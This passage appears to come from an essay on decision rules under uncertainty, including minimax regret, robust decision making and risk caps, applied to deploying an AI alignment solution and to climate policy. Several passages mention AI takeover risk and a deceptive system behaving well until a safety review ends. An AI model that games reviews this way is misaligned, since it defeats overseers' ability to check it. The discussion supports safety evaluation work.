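To use minimax regret with a probability range, the board can treat each value of p from a to b as a possible state. Since B = p\* × (B + L), the expected value of accepting, (1 − p) × B − p × L, equals

(p\* − p) × (B + L).

Rejecting is worth 0. If p is above p\*, rejecting is the better act and accepting falls short by (p − p\*)(B + L), which is largest at the top of the range. If p is below p\*, accepting is better and rejecting falls short by (p\* − p)(B + L), which is largest at the bottom. When p\* lies inside the range, the largest regrets are therefore

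- (b − p\*)(B + L) for accepting;
- (p\* − a)(B + L) for rejecting.

Accepting has the smaller one when b − p\* is less than p\* − a, or

(a + b) / 2 < p\*.

So the board accepts if the midpoint of the range is below the break-even probability. If the board knows nothing about p, the range runs from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and the rule reduces to Savage's.

In the running example, the largest regret is (0.5 − 1/11) × 11 = 4.5 for accepting and (1/11 − 0.001) × 11 = 0.989 for rejecting. The board therefore rejects, which also follows from the midpoint of 0.2505 being above p\*. If the lowest estimate stayed at 0.001, the board would accept once the highest fell below about 0.18, roughly twice p\*.

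The midpoint is the plain average of the two experts' estimates, so with two experts the board makes the same decision it would by averaging. With more experts, the midpoint and the average can differ. If nine experts put p at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.5, the average is about 0.05, which means accepting, but the midpoint is still 0.2505.

Rejecting is the better choice by this standard, but it can fall far short of the best decision, since its largest regret of 0.989 is almost the whole gain from a sound solution. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski measures the value of research by how much it reduces the smallest achievable maximum regret. If new evidence lowered the highest estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.1, the board would accept with a largest regret of 0.1, so the evidence would be worth about 0.89. Evidence that lowered the estimate only to 0.2 would be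 worth nothing by this measure, because the board would still reject and could still forgo 0.989.

Statisticians who study how to assign treatments have derived the same rule. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, consider a planner who wants to treat people who would do strictly better with a treatment than without it. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so even a perfect randomised trial only gives bounds on the share who would benefit. If 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it, the share who recover *because* of the drug could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under minimax regret, the planner should treat a group when the midpoint of its bounds exceeds a threshold set by the gains and losses, which is L / (B + L) in the notation of the payoff table. Here the midpoint is 40%,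 so the planner treats if the harm to a patient who doesn't benefit is less than two-thirds of the gain to one who does. The board's condition is the same, with "is sound" in place of "would benefit".

Others in the same field choose by the worst case. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy whose worst possible welfare is highest, allowing for hidden differences between people who took up a programme and those who didn't. In data from a US job-training programme, a standard method would enrol nearly everyone, while theirs becomes more selective as they allow for larger hidden differences. Under a midpoint rule, the decision would stay the same if the range widened equally in both directions.

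### Compared with whom?

The midpoint rule compares the board's choice with the best choice for someone who knows the correct value of p. Economic theorists often use a more demanding benchmark, the best choice for someone who knows whether the solution is sound. They calculate each act's regret if the solution is sound and if it is unsound, take the expected regret under each p in the range, and choose the act whose highest expected regret is lowest. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, call this *minimax expected regret*.

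Accepting then has an expected regret of p × L, which is at most 5 in the running example. Rejecting has an expected regret of (1 − p) × B, which is at most 0.999, so the board still rejects. If the highest estimate were 0.15 instead of 0.5, the midpoint would be about 0.076, and the board would accept under the midpoint rule. It would still reject under minimax expected regret, because accepting would have an expected regret of up to 1.5. With minimax expected regret, the board accepts only if the highest estimate is below about 0.1.

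It isn't obvious which rival to use. In medicine, a treatment's cure rate is a fact about a population, so it makes sense to ask what a planner who knew it would do. A single alignment solution either works or fails, and it is hard to say what the "correct" p would be, other than the estimate of whoever read the evidence best. This favours the better-informed rival, who knows whether the solution works. But nobody could know that before deployment, so a board judged against this rival is blamed for ignorance it could not have avoided. When everyone accepts a single value of p, both versions amount to maximising expected value.

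### Splitting the difference

So far the board has had to choose one act or the other. Manski's best-known result about minimax regret concerns a planner who can treat different people differently and doesn't know which of two treatments is better. Such a planner always minimizes maximum regret by using both. In the example with cure rates, the planner should give treatment B to 40 / (40 + 15), or about 73%, of patients and treatment A to the rest. If B turns out to be 40 points better, giving A to 27% of patients lowers the overall cure rate by 10.9 points. If A turns out to be 15 points better, giving B to 73% lowers it by the same amount. This regret is smaller than the 15 points the planner would risk by giving everyone B.

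Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Under maximin, by contrast, the planner would still give everyone treatment A.

A board with one system can't divide it among patients, but it could hold a lottery. Applied to the running example, Manski's formula recommends accepting with a probability of

0.989 / (0.989 + 4.5) = 0.18.

The largest regret from this is about 0.81, compared with 0.989 for certain rejection. So a board that followed the rule strictly would have an 18% chance of deploying a system it would otherwise reject.

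Few people would want a company to decide by lottery, and with good reason. The regret of 0.81 is an average over the lottery's results. Once the draw has come out in favour of accepting, the board faces its original choice again, in which accepting has a largest regret of 4.5 and rejecting has 0.989, so by its own rule it should ignore the draw and reject. A planner with thousands of patients doesn't face this problem, because the 27% and the 73% are actual shares of those patients.

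Simply averaging regret hides the difference, which is one motive for a variant that squares regret first and so penalises variation. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) considers a case where the data give no information about which treatment is better and the two possible errors are equally bad. Under ordinary minimax regret, any method that treats half the population on average is optimal, including one that uses the uninformative data as a coin toss. With squared regret, the only optimal choice is to treat exactly half the population every time. For an indivisible decision, squaring makes the lottery less attractive but doesn't rule it out. If the board squares its regret after each possible draw and then averages, the recommended chance of accepting falls from 18% to about 5%.

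*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds that squaring regret leads to treating only a fraction of people, even when the theory is undisputed and the only problem is a limited sample. That fraction matches the probability, under a worst-case prior, that the treatment is better. This is sensible hedging for a health service, but for a decision that nobody can repeat or reverse, it would mean holding a lottery even when the evidence clearly favoured one side.

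Splitting the deployment geographically would be worse than a lottery. Suppose the board deployed the system in a fifth of the world and an unsound system there still caused a global catastrophe. The gain would be 0.2 and the loss would still be 10, so p\* would fall from 0.091 to about 0.02. Diversification works when damage falls in proportion to exposure, which may be true of weaker AI systems whose failures stay local.

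If it is true, the rule can give different answers when a regulator considers applications separately and when it considers them together. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects, which could be two applications to deploy such systems. Suppose wrongly approving one leads to a regret of 3, wrongly refusing one leads to a regret of 4, and either both systems are safe or neither is. If the regulator considers each application separately, it should approve both, because the largest regret is 3 from approving and 4 from refusing. If it considers them together, the largest regret is 6 from approving both, 8 from refusing both and 4 from approving just one. Under the rule, it should then approve one and refuse the other, even though they are identical.

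Where splitting is impossible or the law requires equal treatment of equals, the planner has to choose one treatment for everyone. Manski shows in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the minimax-regret rule then selects whichever treatment would have received the larger share. The board would therefore reject the solution, because acceptance would have received only 18%.

### An option that nobody picks

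Now suppose that the developers mention a third possibility, which is to deploy a much more powerful version of the system at once. It would be worth +20 if the solution is sound and −30 if it isn't. Nobody on the board wants to do this. Without probabilities, the regrets are:

| | Payoff if sound | Payoff if unsound | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | +1 | −10 | 10 | 19 |
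| **Reject** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| **Reckless option** | +20 | −30 | – | 30 |

Adding the reckless option switches the board's choice from rejecting to accepting. The option raises the best possible payoff in the sound state from 1 to 20, which adds 19 to the regret of both accepting and rejecting in that state. Rejecting already had a regret of 1 there, so its worst regret is now 20. Accepting had no regret there, so its worst regret is now 19, since its regret in the unsound state is still 10.

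With the range from 0.001 to 0.5, the midpoint version of the rule would select the reckless option itself, whose largest regret would be only 5. If the reckless option's loss is increased from 30 to 60, the largest regrets are 18.9 for accepting, 19.9 for rejecting and 20 for the reckless option. The board then accepts, again because the reckless option is available, even though it doesn't choose that option.

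The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought a rational choice between two acts should not depend on whether a third act, which the chooser will not take, is available. Decision theorists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Expected value and maxmin expected utility both satisfy it, because adding an option does not change the values of the others.

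Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable extra option. They construct the extra option to be even better in that scenario and very bad in all the others, like the reckless option. They were worried about public infrastructure contracts, where a bidder might gain by submitting a second proposal that it expects to lose. A developer could do the same to get a board to accept a proposed alignment solution, and an opponent could get the board to reject it by adding an imaginary option that does extremely well if the solution is unsound.

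They also show that no other way of combining regrets avoids the difficulty. With three or more options, any continuous rule that depends only on regrets, never favours larger ones and satisfies independence must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who insists on independence therefore still has to assign probabilities.

### What belongs on the menu

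Defenders of minimax regret reply that the reckless option is relevant because it changes what the board could have achieved if the solution is sound, and the rule measures how far a choice falls short of what was achievable. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) sets out conditions that someone who chooses this way does satisfy. Its axioms describe a decision-maker who anticipates regret and also judges how likely the states are, with minimax regret over a set of probabilities as a special case.

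Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, replaces independence with weaker conditions. As Anderson and Zachary summarise one of them, a new option must not change the decision if, in every scenario, some existing option does at least as well (unless the new option is itself chosen). This condition doesn't cover the reckless option, which beats everything else in the sound state, so it can change the decision. Stoye treats violations of full independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity. This fits the running example, because if everyone agreed on p, the reckless option would add the same amount to the expected regret of accepting and rejecting and could not reverse their order.

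This shows that the rule is coherent, but not that a board should adopt it. Manski, who recommends minimax regret, says that such theorems interpret choices rather than prescribe them. The board has learned nothing new about the solution from hearing of the reckless option, and it changes its mind because it could now miss out on a larger gain.

In practice, somebody has to decide which options count. An obvious repair is to leave out anything the board would never choose. But a board that needs a rule to tell it what to choose can't always say in advance what it would never choose. It might instead run the rule, delete the worst option and run it again, which here leads back to rejection. Deleting options until only two remain has its own problem, because comparisons between pairs can go round in a circle. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options, and a simpler one works the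 same way:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Option Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Option Z | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If only X and Y are available, X falls at most 2 short and Y falls at most 3 short, so X wins. By the same calculation, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

A board using minimax regret must also decide whether options that have lapsed stay on the menu. Suppose that on Monday the reckless option is available and the board plans to accept the solution on Tuesday, but the option disappears overnight. If the board drops the option from the menu, it rejects the solution on Tuesday and breaks its own plan. If the board keeps the option on the menu, it deploys a dangerous system partly because of an opportunity that no longer exists. Halpern and Leung report that earlier work on decisions over time left out such forgone opportunities. They find that if the menu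 includes them, it is possible to say when a decision-maker's later choices will match its plans.

New evidence can also lead the board to abandon its plan. When every expert put p at 0.05 but they disagreed about what a scan of the system would mean, either result widened their range for p to between 0.013 and 0.174. The midpoint is about 0.093, just above p\*, so a board using the midpoint rule would have accepted before the scan and would reject after it whatever the result, as would a board using maxmin. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a form of minimax regret in which choices made after seeing the data agree with the plan made beforehand. To fix the best achievable payoff in each state, the proof uses extra options that nobody would choose.

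### Two estimates decide

Planners like minimax regret partly because it seems to let them avoid arguing about probabilities. Anderson and Zachary think it mostly replaces that argument with one about which extreme scenarios to include. They prove that when the decision is a single adjustable quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer under fairly general conditions. With n adjustable quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios are needed, however many the planners have drawn up.

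Their main case is the British electricity system. Each year its operator recommends how much capacity the country should secure for a coming winter. Too little means blackouts, and too much wastes money. The 2015 report put the cost of blackouts at £17,000 per megawatt-hour not supplied and the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. It considered 19 scenarios, five major ones and 14 minor variations such as a severe winter. The minimax-regret recommendation was 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios, both minor variations, alone determined this figure. The planners could have changed any of the other 17 without affecting it, provided none became more extreme than those two.

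The operator examined the issue at length in its 2017 report, and its recommendation for that year held up. But in 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

The midpoint rule has the same weakness because it uses only a and b. Answers in a survey of AI researchers have ranged from 0% to 100%. A board that took its range from all of those answers would get a midpoint of 50%, which gives the same rule as Savage's, regardless of what the other thousand or more respondents had said.

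Opocher lists the related complaint that the worst case in a minimax calculation is often a state of the world that nobody finds plausible. One response is to recompute the worst case after seeing the data, using only the states that are still possible. This helps only if the data rule out some states, and a test that a deceptive system could pass does not rule out deception.

Others reintroduce some judgement about likelihood. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping scenarios around a few core ones and requiring that each extreme variation be less likely than its core scenario, without saying by how much. The planner then looks at the worst case over all the probabilities that meet those conditions. Anderson and Zachary also propose measuring each option against the median option in each scenario instead of the best one, which makes it harder to manipulate the result by adding a single artificial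 proposal. Halpern and Leung multiply the expected regret under each probability distribution by a weight. In the running example, the board would accept if the pessimist's estimate had less than a fifth of the optimist's weight. This is a reasonable way to discount an eccentric estimate, but the board has to agree on the weight, which is not much easier than agreeing on p.

### Regret against averaging in climate policy

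*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compares minimax regret with averaging across models in climate policy, where experts also disagree about theory. It combines published parts into 100 models of the climate and the economy: five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when net removal of carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

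They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, assuming that model was right, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy in every model, 10,000 combinations in all, and recorded how far each policy fell short of the best one for that model. They averaged over uncertainty about the numbers *inside* a model, for which researchers have published probability distributions. They used regret only for the choice between models, just as the midpoint rule applies it to rival values of p.

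The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net emissions by 2050. If all 100 models are given equal probability, the policy with the highest average welfare eliminates them nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on which model is right. Across all combinations of policies and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

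Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much led to roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Most of the highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, as a disputed 2015 study by Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated. Minimax regret therefore favoured strict cuts because the most alarming models made delay look far worse than haste, not because the rule is cautious in general. With the running example's payoffs, the same reasoning favours rejecting an alignment solution. It would favour accepting one if the most alarming credible models were about rivals or other dangers of waiting.

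Rennels and colleagues also ranked the candidates by their average regret across the 100 models. Until 2050, the policy with the lowest average regret was almost the same as the one with the smallest maximum regret. They take this as evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret.

That conclusion seems doubtful. The best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on the policy being considered, so the policy with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare. Anderson and Zachary note that this holds for any set of probabilities. Yet in the study the two policies reach net zero nearly thirty years apart. If the calculations follow the formulas in the paper, the gap must come from which policies were considered, not from a dislike of regret. One policy had to be chosen from 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, while the other did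 not. Some of the gap between minimax regret and averaging may have the same cause. A compromise designed for several models at once might have had a smaller maximum regret than any of the 100, and it might have cut emissions more slowly.

The study also leaves out learning, so each policy is fixed at the start and runs to 2300 even if later evidence shows which model is right. Rennels and colleagues did this to keep the computation manageable. By contrast, a board that rejects an alignment solution now can usually look at the evidence again next year, although accepting it may leave the board nothing further to decide.

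## Robust decision making and acceptable results across many futures

Rennels and colleagues ran 100 climate policies through 100 models and used regret to pick one policy. *Robust decision making* starts with the same kind of computation, but planners use the results mainly to see where each option fails and to design a better one. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method around 2000 at RAND, an American policy research organisation that now uses it to plan for water supplies, energy and coastal resilience.

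### How the method works

Robust decision making builds on two older techniques, according to Mogensen and Thorstad. In scenario planning, managers write detailed plans for two or three imagined futures. In assumption-based planning, they look for the assumptions that would cause a plan to fail if they proved false. Computers let analysts do both for thousands of futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, presents the method as a way to make better decisions without first making better predictions.

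RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps: structuring the decision, generating cases, discovering the scenarios in which a plan fails, and analysing the trade-offs. If the planners can think of a way to fix a failure, they return to the start with a new option.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study that illustrates these steps. In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-saving technology. They first built a simulation of many different energy users. The users' choices affect the economy and government policy, which in turn affect their later choices. Robalino and Lempert then chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.

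Robalino and Lempert then needed futures in which to test the policies. They knew some inputs well, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but others only within a range. There were too many combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 to represent the rest. They varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every case.

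They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies improved with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. They charted which policy did better for each combination of the probability of serious climate damage and the probability that the economy was unlike the textbook one. Analysts then search the combinations they left out for counterexamples. If a counterexample suggests a new policy or a better sample of futures, they repeat the analysis.

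Robust decision making shows in which futures each option does well or badly, but it may not produce a recommendation. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy". It reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, and the decision-makers still have to choose.

### A map for the running example

If the board can only accept or reject, and p is the only unknown, the map shows only that accepting does worse than rejecting when p is above 1/11, which the board already knew. The method is more useful when the board can change its options.

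Suppose the board asks for something that would hold up better at high values of p, and somebody proposes the strict review, which approves 50% of sound solutions and 4% of unsound ones. Its expected value is

0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.04 × 10 × p = 0.5 − 0.9p,

which is positive at every p from 0.001 to 0.5. On these numbers, putting the solution through the review is better than rejecting it outright, whichever expert is right.

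The analysts would then look for whatever could break the new option. The obvious candidate is the 4%, since a system that recognised the review might behave well until it was over. If the review passes a share q of unsound solutions, it beats outright rejection only when

q < 0.05 × (1 − p) / p.

| Catastrophe probability p | The review beats rejecting if it passes fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% of unsound solutions |
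| 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | any share |

So the review fails if p is high *and* the review is easy to fool. These two conditions may occur together, because an expert who expects powerful AI systems to be deceptive will worry about both. At p = 0.5, the review stops being worthwhile at 5%, which is only slightly above the assumed 4%.

This still gives the board something to do. Nobody can measure p directly, but researchers can build deliberately unsound systems, submit them to the review and count how many get through. (The count might be too low if a naturally deceptive system hides better than an artificial one.)

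The board must also decide whether the protection is worth the lower payoff. At p = 0.001, the review yields about 0.5, half as much as outright acceptance. An optimist might think that is too much to give up, and the map doesn't show that this view is wrong.

### Counting futures

Analysts can summarize such a map by the share of futures in which an option succeeds, but for accepting against rejecting, that share depends on how they spread their runs over the disputed range. Accepting wins in about 18% of futures if they sample p evenly on a linear scale from 0.001 to 0.5, and in about 73% if they sample the same range evenly on a logarithmic scale.

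On the plain scale, about 2% of the runs have p below 0.01, and 80% have it above 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in p gets the same number of runs, so 37% fall below 0.01 and 26% above 0.1. Counting every run once treats all runs as equally likely. The sampling scheme therefore acts as a probability distribution over p, although nobody has argued for that distribution and the analysts may have chosen the scheme for convenience.

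Either scheme also implies a single value of p, the average over the runs. The table adds a third scheme, which samples evenly in the logarithm of the odds:

| Runs spread evenly in | Futures in which accepting wins | Average p | Average value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 18% | 0.25 | −1.76 |
| Logarithm of p | 73% | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 67% | 0.10 | −0.10 |

In the bottom row, accepting wins in two-thirds of futures but loses on average, because its losses are much larger than its gains. A count of wins doesn't measure the size of either. Even on the logarithmic scale, where accepting wins in 73% of futures, the average gain is only 0.12.

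The share of futures that favor accepting also depends on the ends of the range. If one more expert put p at one in a million, accepting would be the better choice in 87% of futures on the logarithmic scale, but still in 18% on the plain scale. A board can avoid this dependence on scale and range by looking at the boundary, p = 1/11, which is the same however the analysts sample.

Some of the method's forerunners used such distributions openly. Lempert has cited the *domain criterion*, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966, as an inspiration. Starr's rule picks the act that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments, treating every assignment as equally likely. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed measuring the robustness of a first move by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it keeps open. They noted that this was equivalent to treating all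 the outcomes as equally likely and caring only whether the result was acceptable.

Mogensen and Thorstad find this history awkward for people who adopted the method because they distrusted single probability distributions. A defender can again reply that no value in the range is the one correct p.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two difficulties for this reply. First, writers on robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists and we don't know it. Second, most applications count possible futures, not possible values of p. Exactly one of those futures will happen, so a measure over them looks very much like a probability. For example, if the only two futures are "sound" and "unsound", counting each once gives the solution a 50% chance of failing.

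### Good enough instead of best

When the method's developers do recommend a decision rule, it is usually *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the act that gives acceptable results across the widest set of plausible futures. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to *optimizing*, or looking for the best act. Lempert and colleagues accept optimizing when the probabilities are well known. Otherwise, they again worry that acting on a best guess may end in disaster.

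Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry also counts against maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule, because both depend only on extreme cases. Suppose two tax policies do equally well in the most favourable case and equally badly in the least favourable one, but one does much better in between. That policy seems more robust, yet both rules rank the two equally.

To apply robust satisficing, a board has to define "acceptable". RAND's researchers usually define it as small regret, and Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance on how small. Under this definition, the result again depends on how futures are sampled. If the board tolerates a regret of up to 0.5, accepting meets this standard in 27% of futures on the plain scale and rejecting does in 91%, which favors rejecting. On the logarithmic scale, accepting meets it in 79% and rejecting in 39%, which favors accepting.

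Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, such as a minimum expected value, and their main argument comes from voting theory. If we treat each probability in the range as a voter, Starr's rule works like an ordinary election in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing works like *approval voting*, in which each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

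Ordinary elections can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a policy combining a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If somebody splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. The board could face the same problem. On the logarithmic scale, accepting beats rejecting by 73% to 27%. But if the developers offered three almost identical deployment plans, each best in a third of the favourable futures, each plan would get 24% and rejecting would win.

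Under approval voting, a voter can approve all three plans, so the split does no harm. This works only if adding an option doesn't change what counts as acceptable. A fixed threshold meets this condition, but a regret threshold doesn't, because a better option increases every other option's regret. This is how the reckless option could reverse the choice under minimax regret.

Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards for passing up a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, not just compared with the alternatives. If we discovered that a runaway greenhouse effect would make the planet uninhabitable whatever we did, every option would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

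### What a fixed threshold does to the running example

The table shows the share of futures in which each option reaches a fixed minimum expected value, first on the plain scale and then on the logarithmic one.

| Lowest acceptable value | Accept | Reject | Strict review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% / 73% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.2 | 14% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 67% / 93% |

If the only options are accepting and rejecting, the board rejects with a threshold of 0 and accepts with a threshold of 0.2, on either scale. The verdict no longer depends on the sampling scheme, but it depends entirely on whether the board considers the present situation good enough. People can at least debate that openly, as they already do when they argue about what is lost by waiting.

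The rule also does not account for how far an option falls below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, the board accepts because rejecting never reaches 0.2, even if accepting reaches it in only 14% of futures and may have an expected value as low as −4.5. For a decision that might end in extinction, this seems a more serious defect than vote-splitting.

The rule has a different problem in the top row, where rejecting and the strict review tie at 100%. It permits either, although the review has the higher expected value at every p in the range. Mogensen and Thorstad relate this to the philosopher Michael Slote's argument that a person may rationally choose something good enough even when something better is available. In Slote's example, a dying man is granted a wish and asks for his family to be comfortably off, though he could have asked for more and would have preferred it. Many philosophers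 find it hard to accept that such a choice is rational. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a first requirement, so that the board could then discard rejection because the review is better throughout the range.

Simon argued that someone who looks at options one by one should settle for the first that is "good enough", because searching further takes time and effort. Planners who use RAND's method do look for new options as they go, but they apply the satisficing rule to a set of options they can already compare, so Simon's reason doesn't justify their use of the rule.

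Voting theory gives a different reason, but Mogensen and Thorstad admit that it supports approval voting only in comparison with ordinary elections. Other voting systems also need no threshold, and one of them might be better than approval voting. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule. The methods are also too new to have a track record that could make up for the weak argument, and many of the policies in question will take decades or longer to show results.

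*Info-gap theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, also aims at results that stay acceptable. It defines an option's robustness as how wrong the chooser's best estimate could be before the option stopped meeting a set requirement. Suppose the board's best estimate of p is 0.02 and it requires an expected value of at least 0.2. Accepting meets the requirement until p reaches about 0.073, or 3.6 times the estimate. The strict review meets it until p reaches about 0.33, nearly 17 times the estimate, and rejecting never meets it, so the board chooses the review. The calculation doesn't need a probability for each possible error, but it does need a starting estimate, which is what the experts disagree about. If the board had started from 0.25, accepting would have had no robustness.

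### A cap on monthly risk

A fixed threshold can also limit the danger itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, has suggested a legal cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may take, for example 1% a month. This is one of four ways the group lists in which the US government might slow AI development, and the group thinks it would be the best if the government had time to prepare it. The simpler options include a temporary pause and minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research.

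Under the cap, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company would incur over a coming period. Companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. A company that caught its model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it, which a general speed limit wouldn't provide.

The figure of 1% is only an example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks the cap might reduce the risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk comes to a little under 1% per company per month. If the cap stretched those 18 months to 30, the same total risk would allow only about 0.6% per company per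 month.

The group calls its threshold "enormously high". US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked.

The dispute over probabilities remains under the cap, because somebody has to estimate the monthly risk. The group proposes a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. As with the board's two experts, the choice of average could determine whether a company was over the limit.

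### Two promises at once

A government that caps the risk from AI may also want to limit how long it delays AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped advancing, China would need about a year to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise to keep both limits when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

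In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. Both running the current model and moving to a stronger one create danger. The government caps the monthly *hazard*, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already. It also promises not to delay any stage of AI capability by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed.

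Both promises must hold at every productivity that the government can't rule out, which is the strictest form of robust satisficing. An acceptable result in 99% of cases isn't enough, so there is no need to count futures or choose how to sample them. Whether both promises hold throughout the range depends on the lowest productivity still in it, much as maxmin expected utility depends on the highest p.

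Gan takes the numbers for an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and stresses that they are not estimates. The 75% and 40% figures imply what Gan calls the *fitted* productivity, at which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. To get this figure, Gan has to assume that the proposed cap would work like a 12-month pause at the start. The scenario's own ceiling is about 1.6% a month per company, somewhat looser than the example of 1%.

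A short calculation shows when the two promises conflict:

- Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
- The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would have taken at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

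If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, the 17.2 months become longer, reaching 30 when productivity is 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of that value. If a government can't rule out productivity below that, no policy lets it make both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, since the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model.

Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so the company can then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven-eighths continue to go to safety research.

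| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can it keep both promises? | Catastrophe risk at that productivity | Five-year value of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with a cheaper policy | 8% | 4.1% |

At full speed the risk is 75% with the fitted productivity, and it would be higher if productivity were lower. The 13% loss is an average over five years, and customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The policy in the bottom row loses less because it needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research and leaves some computing power for customers while development continues.

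The risk under this policy is only 8% because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. The ceiling itself would allow a combined risk of about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed, if all three companies stayed exactly at their permitted hazard for the whole 30 months.

The result also assumes that knowledge gained from weak models will continue to protect against strong ones, but a safety method that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one. If half of that knowledge became useless as capabilities grew, the policy would need higher productivity than the fitted value.

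Gan reports that the thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%. This is because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion as the hazard. If the ceiling and the fitted productivity were held fixed and the full-speed risk were 10%, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.2 by the same formula, and the dispute over how dangerous AI is would matter a great deal.

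Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit also guarantees against the worst case, but in their setting the regulator can always stop at the level it would have chosen itself. Gan's government may find that no policy meets both its standards, and it would then have to relax one or find evidence that safety research is more productive than it feared.

### Exploratory models of AI policy

Gan's comparison of rules comes closest to RAND's method. The paper tests them on ten versions of the safety technology to find when they backfire. Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lower the catastrophe risk in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowers the risk by as much as 74 points in some versions but raises it by as much as 24 in others. Rules that move computing power into safety research early do well most consistently, while those that mainly cause delay late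 in development sometimes make things worse.

If safety research achieves nothing, for example, slower progress only means more months with dangerous models running, and the minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points. A planner using RAND's method would call this a failure scenario and ask which early results from safety research would reveal it in time.

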